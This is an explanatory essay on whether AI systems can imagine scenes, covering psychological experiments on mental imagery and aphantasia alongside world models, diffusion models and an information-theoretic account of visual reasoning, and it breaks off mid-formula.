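# Internal visual simulation in AI: what it would take for machines to imagine scenes

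## What imagining a scene means, for people and for machines

Internal visual simulation means forming a picture-like representation of a scene that is not in view, changing it, and using the result to answer a question. People do this when they judge whether a suitcase will fit in the boot of a car. AI researchers are trying to build systems that do something similar with generated images, video or hidden vectors, but their results so far conflict.

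If you fold the right half of a square sheet of paper, eight centimetres on a side, over onto the left, then fold the top half down over the bottom, you get a packet four centimetres square and four layers thick. You then punch one hole through all the layers, one centimetre from the left edge and three from the bottom. Where are the holes when you unfold the sheet? Undoing the second fold copies the hole across the horizontal crease, to a point five centimetres from the bottom. Undoing the first copies both holes across the vertical crease, to points one centimetre from the right edge, making four holes in all.

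The psychologists Ekstrom, Dermen and Harman turned such puzzles into a standard test in 1976. The version in *When it all falls down*, a study of spatial skill and intuitive physics, has 20 puzzles, each with five possible answers. Solving one takes several distinct operations. Following the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's theory, *Assessing mental imagery in clinical psychology* (Pearson, Deeprose and colleagues, 2013) lists four: generation, maintenance, transformation and inspection.

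Generation is forming the scene, either from something just seen or from long-term memory. Maintenance is keeping it stable. According to Pearson and colleagues, an image lasts about a quarter of a second without effort, and even with effort people struggle to hold one clearly for more than a few seconds. In the paper-folding puzzle, the solver has to remember the first crease while working on the second. Transformation is changing the scene, here by undoing the folds in reverse order. Inspection is getting information from the scene, such as the number of holes in the paper or the shape of an imagined fox's ear. *Domain-Specificity of Creativity*, a study of imagery and visual creativity, used paper folding to measure transformation alone, but a wrong answer can come from any of the four operations. A person or a machine may unfold the sheet correctly and then miscount the holes, and a single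 accuracy score will not show which operation failed.

### Imagery, simulation and world models

Mental imagery is the forming and changing of a picture-like representation of something not currently seen. Early psychologists defined it by how it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* prefers a definition by function, "perceptual representation not triggered directly by sensory input", partly because people's reports vary so much. People with aphantasia report no conscious imagery at all, and at least some of them seem to have imagery they are unaware of. A definition by function is also the convenient one for machines, since it lets researchers ask what a system represents and what it does with the representation without first settling whether it has experiences. (Whether human imagery really has the format of a picture is an old dispute in psychology.)

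Object imagery concerns how things look (their colour, texture and shape), while spatial imagery concerns where they are and how they move. *Imagery-related eye movements in 3D space depend on individual differences* describes a questionnaire that sorts people by which of these they rely on. But Redžepi, Avdagić and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, warn against treating the two as a strict dichotomy, because one task can draw on both. The paper puzzle is almost purely spatial, since the colour of the sheet doesn't matter.

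A related distinction is between simulation, which updates the state of an imagined scene, and rendering, which produces a picture of that state. Video games use a physics engine for the first and a separate graphics engine for the second. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, argue that human mental simulation has the same basic split. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* describes a similar theory, in which the mind first "derenders" what it sees into objects and positions, then advances those step by step to predict what happens next. For the folded sheet, simulation means tracking where the creases and holes are, and rendering means drawing the paper. A system can do one well without the other. It might give the correct coordinates of all four holes without drawing anything, or draw a realistically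 lit sheet that has only three holes.

AI researchers discuss these abilities under the name of world models, which are models that predict unseen parts of a scene or what will follow an action. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea formally. The world has a state *s* that nobody sees directly. An observer receives an observation *o* = *e*(*s*, φ), where φ fixes the view, such as a camera position or a verbal description with a certain emphasis. World reconstruction is predicting an observation from a new view, given observations from a few other views, as when somebody pictures the back of the sheet after seeing the front. World simulation is predicting the next observation, given the earlier observations and the actions taken, as when somebody pictures the sheet after one unfolding. A chain of such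 predictions is called a rollout.

The term "world model" covers very different products. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason with small-scale models of reality. It sorts today's systems by what they output: renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce a state that people and programs can compute on, and planners produce actions. To show a renderer's weakness, the essay describes a generated drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when one tries to drive through the streets. A system can therefore be called a world model even if it has no dependable state behind its pictures.

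### How the models make words and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network runs the text so far through all its layers once (a forward pass) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that large models did better at arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems if the prompt contained a few worked examples with the steps written out. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how chain of thought works inside the network, describes two benefits. The written text serves as external memory for interim results, and every extra token brings another forward pass, so a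 computation too long for one pass can be spread over many.

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, but puts out only text. An encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting network converts these vectors to the size the language model uses for its own tokens, and the model then processes the patches and words together. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL, an openly released ByteDance model that takes in images this way and can also make them. The largest image it accepts, 980 pixels on a side, becomes 4,900 patches.

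Once a vision-language model has encoded a picture, the visual features stay fixed, and each new word depends on them, the question and the words so far. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls this thinking *about* images. In thinking *with* images, a reasoning step can itself be visual, and later steps can depend on it. This category includes crops that an external tool cuts from the given photograph, diagrams that the model draws by writing code, and pictures that the model generates itself. A crop helps a model examine what is already in the photograph, so it has little to do with imagining. The narrower notion that matters for imagination is the visual thought, an image that a model generates as an intermediate step and then uses to answer. For example, a model has a visual thought if it draws the folded packet as an opened sheet and counts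 the holes in its own drawing, rather than reasoning only from a photograph of the packet.

Drawing needs different machinery. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain the common method. In training, one adds noise to real pictures until nothing else remains, and the network learns to run the process backwards. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit, so that coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. Flow models are a close relative that treat the journey from noise to picture as a smooth path. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) writes one step along the path as

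xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) · v(xᵢ, tᵢ, c)

where xᵢ is the current noisy image, c is the encoded prompt, and t falls from 1 (all noise) to 0 (a clean image). The network computes v, which fixes the direction from the current image towards the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. The program moves the image a short way in that direction and asks the network again. Each such pass is a denoising step.

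Denoising steps don't simulate the sheet unfolding, though they are easy to mistake for steps of simulation. Halfway through, the program has a noisy image of the finished sheet rather than an image of a half-unfolded sheet. Nothing in the procedure reflects a hole across a crease. If the holes appear in the right places, either the network learned from other pictures where they belong or the prompt already stated their positions.

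A unified multimodal model reads and generates text and images. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) divides such models into an encoder for each kind of input, a shared backbone (usually a language model) and a decoder for each kind of output. Deng and colleagues compare three ways of joining the parts. The first turns pictures into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, like words. This is simple to build but slow, and the pictures are worse than those of diffusion models. The second attaches a separate diffusion model to a language model. This trains quickly, but all the information from the language model has to pass through a small number of vectors. The third trains a single network for both jobs, which requires much more computation.

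BAGEL uses a single network with two sets of weights, one for text and image understanding and the other for image generation. The two exchange information at every layer. The model generates text token by token and images with a flow method. When an image is finished, the program replaces the noisy tokens in the model's context with clean ones, so that later text and images can use them. This feedback makes visual thought mechanically possible, because the model can draw the unfolded sheet and then count the holes in its drawing. Only experiments can show whether it actually uses the drawing.

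### The forms an imagined scene can take

A machine can keep track of a scene without drawing it. It could represent the folded sheet in at least six formats.

| Format | The folded sheet in that format |
|---|---|
| Words or coordinates | "Holes at (1, 3), (1, 5), (7, 3) and (7, 5), in centimetres from the bottom left corner." |
| Drawing or simulator code | A short program stores the hole at (1, 3), adds a copy with *y* replaced by 8 − *y*, then copies both with *x* replaced by 8 − *x*, and draws the result. |
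| Latent visual tokens | A few vectors, unreadable to a person, carry the layout of the holes forward to the next words. |
| Images | A generated picture shows the flat sheet with its four holes, perhaps after another picture of the sheet half open. |
| Video | A clip shows the packet opening one fold at a time while the holes come into view. |
| Explicit 3D scene | A mesh of the sheet has hinges along its creases, and a program can open it and look at it from any side. |

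A latent visual token is a vector meant to carry visual content. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) treats these tokens as one of two main routes to visual imagination in machines, the other being generated images. Ordinarily, a model converts its last internal vector, the hidden state, into a word before going on. In Mirage, a system Yang, Yu and colleagues built and describe in *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025), the model can output a special token that switches off this conversion, so the hidden state itself becomes the next input. The model produces no pixels. Yang and colleagues took this approach because people, too, seem to reason with rough sketches of what matters and seldom with photorealistic pictures. Training alone cannot guarantee that a latent visual token carries visual content, so researchers still have to check that it does.

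The same puzzle can carry different information in different formats. In *MentalBlackboard*, Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a large set of folding puzzles from a 3D simulation of a sheet, then gave models the same kind of puzzle as video, as flat images, and as a text grid of digits and letters. The letters could encode the shape of a hole but not the direction it points in. Text is sometimes enough, though. When a puzzle has two folds parallel to the edges, a model may solve it with only arithmetic, such as 8 − 3 = 5, so a correct answer is weak evidence of visual imagination. Wu and colleagues also allow for implicit world modelling, in which the network tracks the state in its hidden layers without producing a description or image of it, so the lack of a picture is weak evidence against simulation.

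### What the evidence has to show

One test of imagination is whether the system produces the right scene. For the folded sheet, this can be checked by counting the holes and measuring their positions. Yilmaz and colleagues ask for the full list of holes rather than a multiple-choice answer, because a solver given options can rule out the implausible ones without unfolding anything. They give partial credit by dividing the number of correct holes by the sum of the true number and any surplus, so a model that lists all four holes and adds a fifth that doesn't exist scores 4/5. Most scenes that a robot or a designer needs to imagine have no such answer key, which makes it easy to mistake a convincing picture for a correct one.

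A model may draw the sheet and then give the same answer it would have given without the drawing. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) makes a similar point about chains of thought, which later computation may ignore, and proposes a test. The test compares a model's direct answer with its answers after its own written steps, after correct steps supplied by the experimenter, after steps with one small error, and after irrelevant text of the same length. The same design can be used with pictures. The experimenter can replace the model's intermediate picture with a correct one, or move one hole and see whether the answer changes to match. The irrelevant text is an important control because *Opening the Black Box* reports findings that extra tokens can help regardless of their meaning, just by giving the model more forward passes. A model that improves when it draws may therefore be benefiting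 only from the extra computation.

Su and colleagues say that processing visual information takes orders of magnitude more computation than processing text, and each further picture in a chain adds more. A fair way to judge whether the gain is worth it is to compare generating pictures with the method that works with the least effort. In Su and colleagues' example, a model could generate a simulation of a sofa going through a doorway, but measuring the doorway is quicker and more reliable.

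## What experiments on people show about mental images

Psychologists began testing for imagination long before AI researchers did. Nobody can look at another person's mental image, so psychologists inferred its contents from response times, mistakes and drawings, and later from brain activity. Their experiments are good evidence that people can get answers from an imagined scene. They are much weaker evidence about the scene's format or how much detail it needs, which matter most to somebody building a machine that imagines scenes.

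### Turning and scanning imagined objects

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, timed eight adults as they compared pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the 1,600 pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation, by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other. A mirror image has the same bends and lengths as the original, so participants could not spot a mismatch from a single odd feature. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

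People took about one second to answer when the two objects had the same orientation, and four to six seconds, depending on the person, when the orientations were 180 degrees apart. Between those extremes, the time rose linearly with the angle for every participant. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed of mental rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second. Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong.

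Half of the "same" pairs differed by a rotation in depth and half by a rotation flat on the page. Participants took no longer on the depth pairs, even though only a rotation in depth changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing. Someone matching the drawings themselves should have found those pairs harder. All eight participants said they had imagined rotating one object in space until it lined up with the other. Knowing the axis and direction beforehand cut their times by at most 20%, which Shepard and Metzler took as a tentative sign that participants spent most of the time on the rotation itself.

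Stephen Kosslyn used similar methods to study how people inspect mental images. In a well-known 1978 experiment, he and two colleagues had people memorise a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. With the map gone, participants focused on one landmark in their image, heard the name of another, and pressed a button when they had mentally travelled there. The farther apart the two landmarks were on the map, the longer this took. Kosslyn also asked people to picture a rabbit beside an elephant or beside a fly, and then asked about the rabbit. According to an online textbook's page on *Mental Imagery*, people answered more slowly when they had pictured the elephant, because the rabbit then took up only a small part of the image. Small details seemed harder to make out, as they are in a small photograph.

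### Discovering something new in an image

An experiment by Chambers and Reisberg in 1985 suggested that people can't find things in a mental image that they didn't knowingly put there, which would make imagination less useful. It used ambiguous drawings such as the duck/rabbit, in which the duck's bill doubles as the rabbit's ears. People who had seen only one of the two animals formed a mental image of the drawing and tried to find the other. *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) reports that none of them succeeded until they had drawn the figure from memory and looked at the drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image is only an interpretation, with no raw shape underneath to interpret again.

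Finke and colleagues thought this claim was too strong, and tested it by having people build mental images from spoken instructions. In their first experiment, twelve students closed their eyes and combined pairs of familiar shapes, such as an H with an X on top of it. The students reported 120 new geometric forms, such as triangles, and 39 new symbols or objects, including a tilted hourglass. But most of these were only parts of the combined figure, while the duck/rabbit test requires people to see the whole figure differently.

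The second experiment dealt with whole figures. In one sequence, students imagined a B, rotated it 90 degrees to the left, put a triangle of the same width below it pointing down, and removed the horizontal line, which produces a heart. Judging by the students' later drawings, they carried out the steps correctly on 43 of 72 trials. On 25 of those 43, they had named the intended object from their image before drawing it, and on five more they had named something else that fitted, such as a double-scoop ice cream cone for the heart. On the 14 trials where they got the steps badly wrong, they never named a fitting object. This is strong evidence that they weren't guessing from the words, because guesses would sometimes have been right even when the image was wrong.

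A third experiment tested guessing directly by asking twelve new students for a guess after every step. For the most famous item, the instructions were to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and put a capital J at the bottom, which makes an umbrella. Nobody named any of the six target objects after the first step. After the second step there were three correct guesses in 72, all of them for an hourglass that needed only one more rotation. When students carried out all the steps correctly, they named the object on 23 of 48 trials.

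The umbrella and a musical note accounted for 18 of the 23 successes. Students correctly assembled a clock face or a yield sign on ten trials, but did not recognise it on any of them. The successes refute the claim that people can never discover an unexpected object in a mental image, but how often they do so depends heavily on the object.

Finke and colleagues suggest that people miss some patterns in their mental images partly because the images fade quickly and people generate them part by part. A shape that cuts across several parts may therefore never be wholly present at one moment. In an older experiment by Reed, people pictured two overlapping triangles and easily confirmed that a triangle was in the figure, but they rarely noticed a parallelogram made from pieces of both.

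A drawing doesn't fade as a mental image does. In the second experiment, students assembled the figure correctly but missed the intended object on 18 trials, and on 15 of these they recognised it as soon as they looked at their own drawing. In *Externalizing Imagery*, Vallée-Tourangeau and Ross studied this effect with 29 students and three objects. The students named the object from their mental image on 42% of trials, and only after drawing it on another 29%. They rated their surprise at about 70 out of 100 when they found the answer in the drawing, and about 20 when they found it in the image. However, everyone who drew also had another 30 seconds to think, and no comparison group spent that time thinking without drawing.

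Coming up with an idea takes more than recognising an umbrella that an experimenter has planned. Vallée-Tourangeau and Ross describe a 1988 experiment by Finke in which people heard the names of three shapes, picked at random from a set of 15, and had to combine them into something recognisable. They succeeded on about 40% of trials, and judges rated about 15% of those results highly creative, which is roughly one in seventeen of all trials.

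Finke's later invention task comes closer to design. *Does Labelling Preinventive Forms Cause Functional Fixedness?*, an undergraduate thesis by Preis (2020), describes the task. A person mentally joins three parts into an object with no purpose yet, then receives a category such as furniture or weapons and has to work out what the object could be for. Highly creative inventions were most common when the experimenter chose the category. Preis's own 80 participants gave a single imagined form six different uses in turn, taking about 21 seconds for each. An image that doesn't yet represent anything can evidently lead to many ideas.

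Whether imagery makes people more inventive is less clear. In *Domain-Specificity of Creativity*, people who did better at paper folding also produced more original and more practical inventions in a version of Finke's task. But imagery scores and other measures together did not significantly predict the rated creativity of participants' drawings. A meta-analysis cited by Vallée-Tourangeau and Ross found an average correlation of only 0.15 between imagery and creativity, with differences in imagery accounting for between 1% and 4% of the differences in creativity. None of these experiments compared people who used imagery to invent with people who worked from a written list of parts, so they show that people can invent with images, but not whether the images help.

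### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what kind of representation produces these results. In Kosslyn's account, a mental image is like a picture on a computer screen. Each part of the image stands for a part of the object, and distances in the image stand for distances in the world, so people can scan and rotate it. Zenon Pylyshyn held that the underlying representation is closer to language, a structure of symbols such as "the hook is below the dome". His book *Seeing and Visualizing* devotes several chapters to what he calls the puzzle of mental imagery.

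Pylyshyn's best-known objection is that response times may reflect what people already know about seeing rather than the format of their mental images. People know that it takes longer to look across a whole island than across a beach. When an experimenter asks them to imagine travelling between two landmarks, they may take this as a request to act out what seeing the journey would be like, and so wait longer before pressing the button for a longer journey.

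This objection is less convincing for mental rotation, because Shepard and Metzler asked only whether two shapes matched and told people to answer as fast as they could. But there are other possible explanations for why response time rises in a straight line with the angle. A program could store a shape's ten cubes as a list of coordinates, turn them by five degrees, check for a match, and repeat. It would need four turns for a difference of 20 degrees and 36 for 180, so its running time would also rise in a straight line, even though it never contains a picture. A program that calculated the whole rotation at once would take the same time for every angle. The line is therefore decent evidence that people work through intermediate orientations, but poor evidence about the format in which they represent the shapes. Funt (1983) derived the same line from the constraints of parallel processing.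 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rotation results at first seemed to pose a difficulty for the idea of the mind as a digital computer.

Brain imaging seemed likely to give more direct evidence of whether mental images have a spatial layout. The first areas of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes are laid out like a map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. If those areas are active while a person imagines something with their eyes closed, the image may well have a spatial layout too. They often are active, but more weakly and diffusely than in seeing, and much of the activity during imagining is in frontal and parietal regions. In *Thinking Visually*, Kirby and Kosslyn (1990) had already treated imagery as a use of high-level vision, which draws on stored knowledge, rather than low-level vision, which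 detects edges and is driven only by the eyes.

Activity in a map-like area also leaves open whether the brain uses that map to reach its answer or whether the activity is a by-product. Kosslyn himself came to accept that thinking relies on language-like representations as well as sensory ones, a view for which *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* cites a paper he wrote with Joel Pearson. If people have both, it is useful to ask which one they use for a given task, and people who report having no mental pictures are a good group to study for this.

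### Reasoning without conscious pictures

*Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* estimates that about 2% to 5% of people have aphantasia, the inability to form visual images at will. The condition varies from person to person. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, only 26% of participants with aphantasia reported having no imagery in any sense, including sound and touch. The participants with aphantasia as a group also reported more trouble remembering events from their lives and imagining future ones. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes interviews in which people with aphantasia gave fewer details of the events they were asked to imagine.

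Mental rotation should be very hard for people who can't form mental images if it depends on a conscious picture. Modern research on such people began with MX, an architect who suddenly found that he could no longer picture his wife's face. Researchers gave him a rotation test along with ten men of similar age and occupation. *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* reports that he was about as accurate as they were but almost 40% slower. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that his response times rose between 0 and 40 degrees and then stayed nearly flat up to 160, while the other men's kept climbing. MX said that he had been comparing the angles between parts of the two objects. This is about the best evidence that response times can provide, since they reveal little about the format of a mental representation but can show that someone isn't mentally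 rotating an object.

Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, tested a large group on two tasks, one with block shapes like Shepard and Metzler's and one with human figures. On both, people with aphantasia were slower and more accurate than people with ordinary imagery. Other studies in the systematic review also found them at least as accurate. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* interprets the result as evidence that careful reasoning works better than instinct. That may be right, but people generally make fewer mistakes when they take longer, so some of the extra accuracy may come from the extra time rather than from a better method.

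One of the three main explanations of how people with aphantasia manage these tasks is that they use rules or descriptions instead of images. This fits both MX's account of what he did and his flat response times.

A second explanation is that people with aphantasia have lost object imagery but kept spatial imagery. Phillips supports this with physical measurements in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*. When one eye sees a red pattern and the other a green one, people see the two alternately, and imagining red beforehand usually makes the red one more likely to appear first. People with aphantasia do not show this effect. They also lack the usual change in pupil size when they try to imagine something bright, and the usual skin response to a frightening story. These effects all depend on colour, brightness or vividness, whereas mental rotation depends on imagining layout,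 which Phillips thinks people with aphantasia can still do. In a longer paper, *Aphantasia reimagined*, he criticises the standard questionnaire for aphantasia because it places everyone on one scale of vividness and so cannot distinguish the two kinds of imagery.

The third explanation is that the images are there but unconscious. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Cabbai and colleagues, which *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* summarises. People with aphantasia listened to evocative sounds, such as a cat meowing, and reported no image, but their primary visual cortex carried information about what they had heard. When the participants tried to imagine something deliberately, the researchers could decode nothing above chance. Mental rotation is a deliberate task, so the experiment offers only limited support for explaining it by unconscious images.

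Spared spatial imagery seems to fit most of the group findings, but MX's case probably requires the first explanation. People with aphantasia need not all use the same method. The evidence does establish that a person can pass a standard test of visual imagery without experiencing a visual image.

### Physical intuition as noisy simulation

Rotation has a right answer that a person can calculate. Judging whether a stack of plates will topple is more like the imagining that people do every day, and an influential theory holds that they do it by simulation. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that the mind contains something like the physics engine of a video game, which runs on imprecise information. Somebody looking at a tower of blocks knows only roughly where each block is. The simulation therefore starts several times from slightly different positions and lets gravity act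 on each version. In its simplest form, the judgement is an average over *K* runs:

P(fall) ≈ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K) / K

Here f is 1 if the tower falls in that run and 0 if it stays up. If it falls in seven runs out of ten, the person feels about 70% sure that it will fall. The noise also explains why people typically expect a precariously balanced tower to fall even when it is stable. Small errors in the block positions bring it down in most of the runs.

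*Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* notes that people's predictions match those of noisy simulations, but also gives reasons to doubt that people simulate. People are good at finding shortcuts, and in some experiments they seem to have relied on a quick, fairly inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did, without simulating anything. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* points out that the simulation theory also does little to specify the memory and attention a simulation would need. That study found that people's memories of towers are biased towards physical stability, so a simulation may start from a distorted state.

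Memory and attention severely limit mental simulation. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Balaban and Ullman report nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched a ball bounce until it vanished, then imagined the rest of its path and responded when it should have hit the ground. They were fairly accurate with one ball. With two, their responses fitted a model that moves only one ball at a time much better than a model that moves both together. For example, if one ball should land after one second and the other after two, someone who imagined both together would respond at one and two seconds, while someone who finished the first before starting the second would respond at one and three seconds.

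Balaban and Ullman ruled out several more mundane explanations for the difficulty. It did not come from having to make two responses, and it remained when the physics was very simple and when the balls passed behind something instead of vanishing. Making the balls move as a group reduced the difficulty but did not remove it. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), the researchers had expected a limit of three or four objects, and offering people money for correct answers made no difference. People did far better when both balls stayed visible.

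Still images are less demanding. In Undark, the psychologist Rebecca Keogh describes an experiment that used colour priming to measure how many things people could imagine at once. Priming fell to chance at about three or four items, and people rated their images as less vivid as the number of items increased.

A limit of one moving object is hard to reconcile with the theory of noisy simulation, because a falling tower has many blocks. People might treat the tower as one object, or simulate only the block that looks most likely to slip. Or they might not simulate the tower at all. In the Gazette, Ullman says he can close his eyes and watch a tower fall without feeling limited, which suggests that people are poor judges of how much of an imagined scene they are computing.

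Mental images also leave out a lot. Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman found in 2023 that when people imagine a simple scene, such as a person pushing a ball off a table, they often cannot say what colour the ball was or what the person looked like, because their image never included those details. The Harvard Gazette's *Cognitive scientist explains how we 'see' what isn't real* describes Ullman's view that people begin with the ideas of a person, a ball and a table, then arrange them in space, and fill in features such as colour only later, if at all. The finding seems compatible with both Pylyshyn's account and Kosslyn's. A sentence can easily leave out the colour of a ball, which fits Pylyshyn's. A photograph can't, but a sketch can, and Kosslyn's account has people generating images one part at a time.

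### Whether simulation can do without rendering

Balaban and Ullman argue that the mind simulates a scene separately from rendering it as a picture. If so, we would expect people to be able to imagine a ball's path without imagining its colour. Balaban and Ullman also cite people with aphantasia, who rotate shapes accurately while reporting no mental picture. On this view, people with aphantasia can simulate a scene but not render it.

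*Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (Luo, Gao and Deng, 2025) argues that the evidence doesn't neatly separate simulation from rendering. Its first objection is that nobody has clearly said what spatial imagery contains. Defenders of spatial imagery say it is neutral between sight and touch, but they explain it by having people imagine grasping and turning a shape, which involves the senses again.

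The split between simulation and rendering relies on an older division between two visual pathways in the brain, a dorsal one for location and action and a ventral one for recognising objects. In their main argument, Luo and colleagues cite evidence that the two pathways are closely connected. In one experiment, researchers could tell which object a subject was seeing from activity in the posterior parietal cortex, part of the supposedly spatial dorsal pathway, even when the subject reported nothing. Luo and colleagues suggest that simulation and visual experience draw on the same detailed representation, and that aphantasia is a failure in a later step that turns this representation into an experience. In support, they cite a study of twelve people who had lost their imagery through brain damage. All twelve had damage in areas connected to the left fusiform gyrus, a region important for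 imagery, and none had significant damage in the prefrontal regions that, on this theory, monitor the representation.

This evidence shows that detailed visual information reaches the regions that handle space, but not that people need the detail to rotate a shape, since a brain region can carry information that a task doesn't use. Luo and colleagues also concede that rendering may contribute nothing directly to spatial reasoning. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their title suggests. Both sides accept that a person can solve a spatial problem without experiencing a picture, but they disagree about how detailed the hidden state has to be.

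Luo and colleagues conclude that machines will need more than coarse, abstract models of a scene. They point out that robots plan and handle objects much better when their controllers include large pretrained vision models. But a robot needs good vision to know what is in front of it, whether or not it imagines anything, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much detail an imagined scene requires. The detail needed probably depends on what the machine is predicting. It can predict where a ball will land from the ball's position and speed, but to predict whether the ball will slip from a wet hand, it needs to know something about the ball's surface.

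### What carries over to machines

A machine that copied human imagination would keep a sparse scene, with a few objects in roughly the right places. It would fill in a detail only when a question required it, and move one thing at a time. A video generator, by contrast, has to give every pixel in every frame a colour. When asked about the path of a ball, it must also draw the pattern on the carpet, which takes computation and creates more chances for error.

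But there is no good reason to assume that a machine should copy these limits. The limit of one moving object may be a quirk of the brain, and an ordinary physics program can move a thousand balls at once. Mental images also fade, whereas a picture that a model has generated can stay unchanged for as long as the model needs it. In that respect the picture is more like a drawing, and Finke's students found most of the objects they had missed in their heads once they drew on paper. Drawing helped them because they could already see well and recognise an umbrella at a glance, so a model that draws well but is poor at recognising objects would get much less from its own sketches.

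A machine may also manage without a picture, as MX did when he compared angles. Researchers have given a version of Finke's letter puzzles to language models that work only in words. Whether a model gains anything from a picture depends on what it can already do without one, and experiments on people can't measure that.

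## When a picture should help reasoning, in theory

Wu and colleagues also worked out mathematically when an intermediate picture should help a model reason. They proved two main theorems. One bounds the error in the final answer, and the other bounds how much an observation can contribute to the next step. Both measure information but not the computation needed to extract it. That is a serious omission, because a picture a model draws for itself contains no new information about the scene. Any benefit has to come from making the reasoning easier or from making better use of knowledge the model gained in training.

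### Reasoning as a chain of steps and observations

As before, *s* is the hidden state of the world, which a model can access only through observations such as photographs, sketches and sentences. An action *a* changes *s* to a new state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Each observation requires choosing what to include and whether to express it in words or pixels. For example, if a sentence and a sketch both give only the positions of the holes in a folded sheet, they have the same content in different forms.

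In formulas, reconstruction from *n* known views is

*p*(oₙ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₙ)

and simulation from the observations and actions up to time *t* is

*p*(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

A model could do either by estimating *s* and then generating an observation from the estimate. Today's generators have no explicit variable for *s* and learn to map old observations directly to new ones.

Wu and colleagues then describe reasoning as a chain of pairs:

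R = (r₁, o₁), (r₂, o₂), …, (rₘ, oₘ)

Here rᵢ is a step of reasoning in text and oᵢ is the observation that follows from it. The question is r₀, the given image is o₀, and the answer is rₘ₊₁. For the folded sheet, r₁ is the decision to open the top half, and o₁ shows the half-open sheet with two holes. The next step, r₂, is the decision to open the right half, o₂ shows the flat sheet with four holes, and r₃ is the answer, "four". The training examples in *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) have this form. A chain with N pictures has N + 1 blocks of text around them, and the first block explains which picture will come next and why.

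The chain is visual world modelling if the observations are images, and verbal world modelling if they are descriptions such as coordinates. If the model leaves out the observations, it has to track the state in its hidden layers.

### The two theorems

The first theorem compares a model with an ideal reasoner. Let *p* stand for the ideal reasoner's probabilities and *q* for the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(*p* ‖ *q*) measures how far apart they are, and it is zero when they agree. If the ideal reasoner is certain that there are four holes and the model gives that answer a probability of one half, the divergence is one bit. If the model gives it a quarter, the divergence is two bits. Theorem 1 is:

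D[*p*(answer) ‖ *q*(answer)] ≤ Σ D[*p*(rᵢ) ‖ *q*(rᵢ)] + Σ D[*p*(oᵢ) ‖ *q*(oᵢ)]

The probabilities on the left depend on the question and the given image. Those on the right also depend on everything earlier in the chain, and the divergences there are averaged over the chains that the ideal reasoner might produce. The first sum is the reasoning error, which grows if the model tends to open the wrong fold. The second is the world-modelling error, which grows if the model opens the right fold but draws a hole in the wrong place. The inequality holds because the divergence for a whole chain equals the sum of the divergences of its parts, and the divergence for the answer alone can't be larger than the divergence for the whole chain.

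A model that produces no observations has no world-modelling error. But its reasoning error will probably be higher, because at each step it has to work out where all the holes are without writing them down or drawing them.

Theorem 2 is about how much the observations help. It measures uncertainty in bits, so that a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit and a choice among four takes two. Let H(rᵢ | …) be the uncertainty about the ideal next step, given whatever stands after the bar. The gain from the observations is the amount by which they reduce it:

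gain = H(rᵢ | o₀, r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁) − H(rᵢ | o₀, r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Wu and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative, and that

gain ≤ min[ I(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁ ; s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), I(rᵢ ; s₀, …, sᵢ₋₁, r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁) ]

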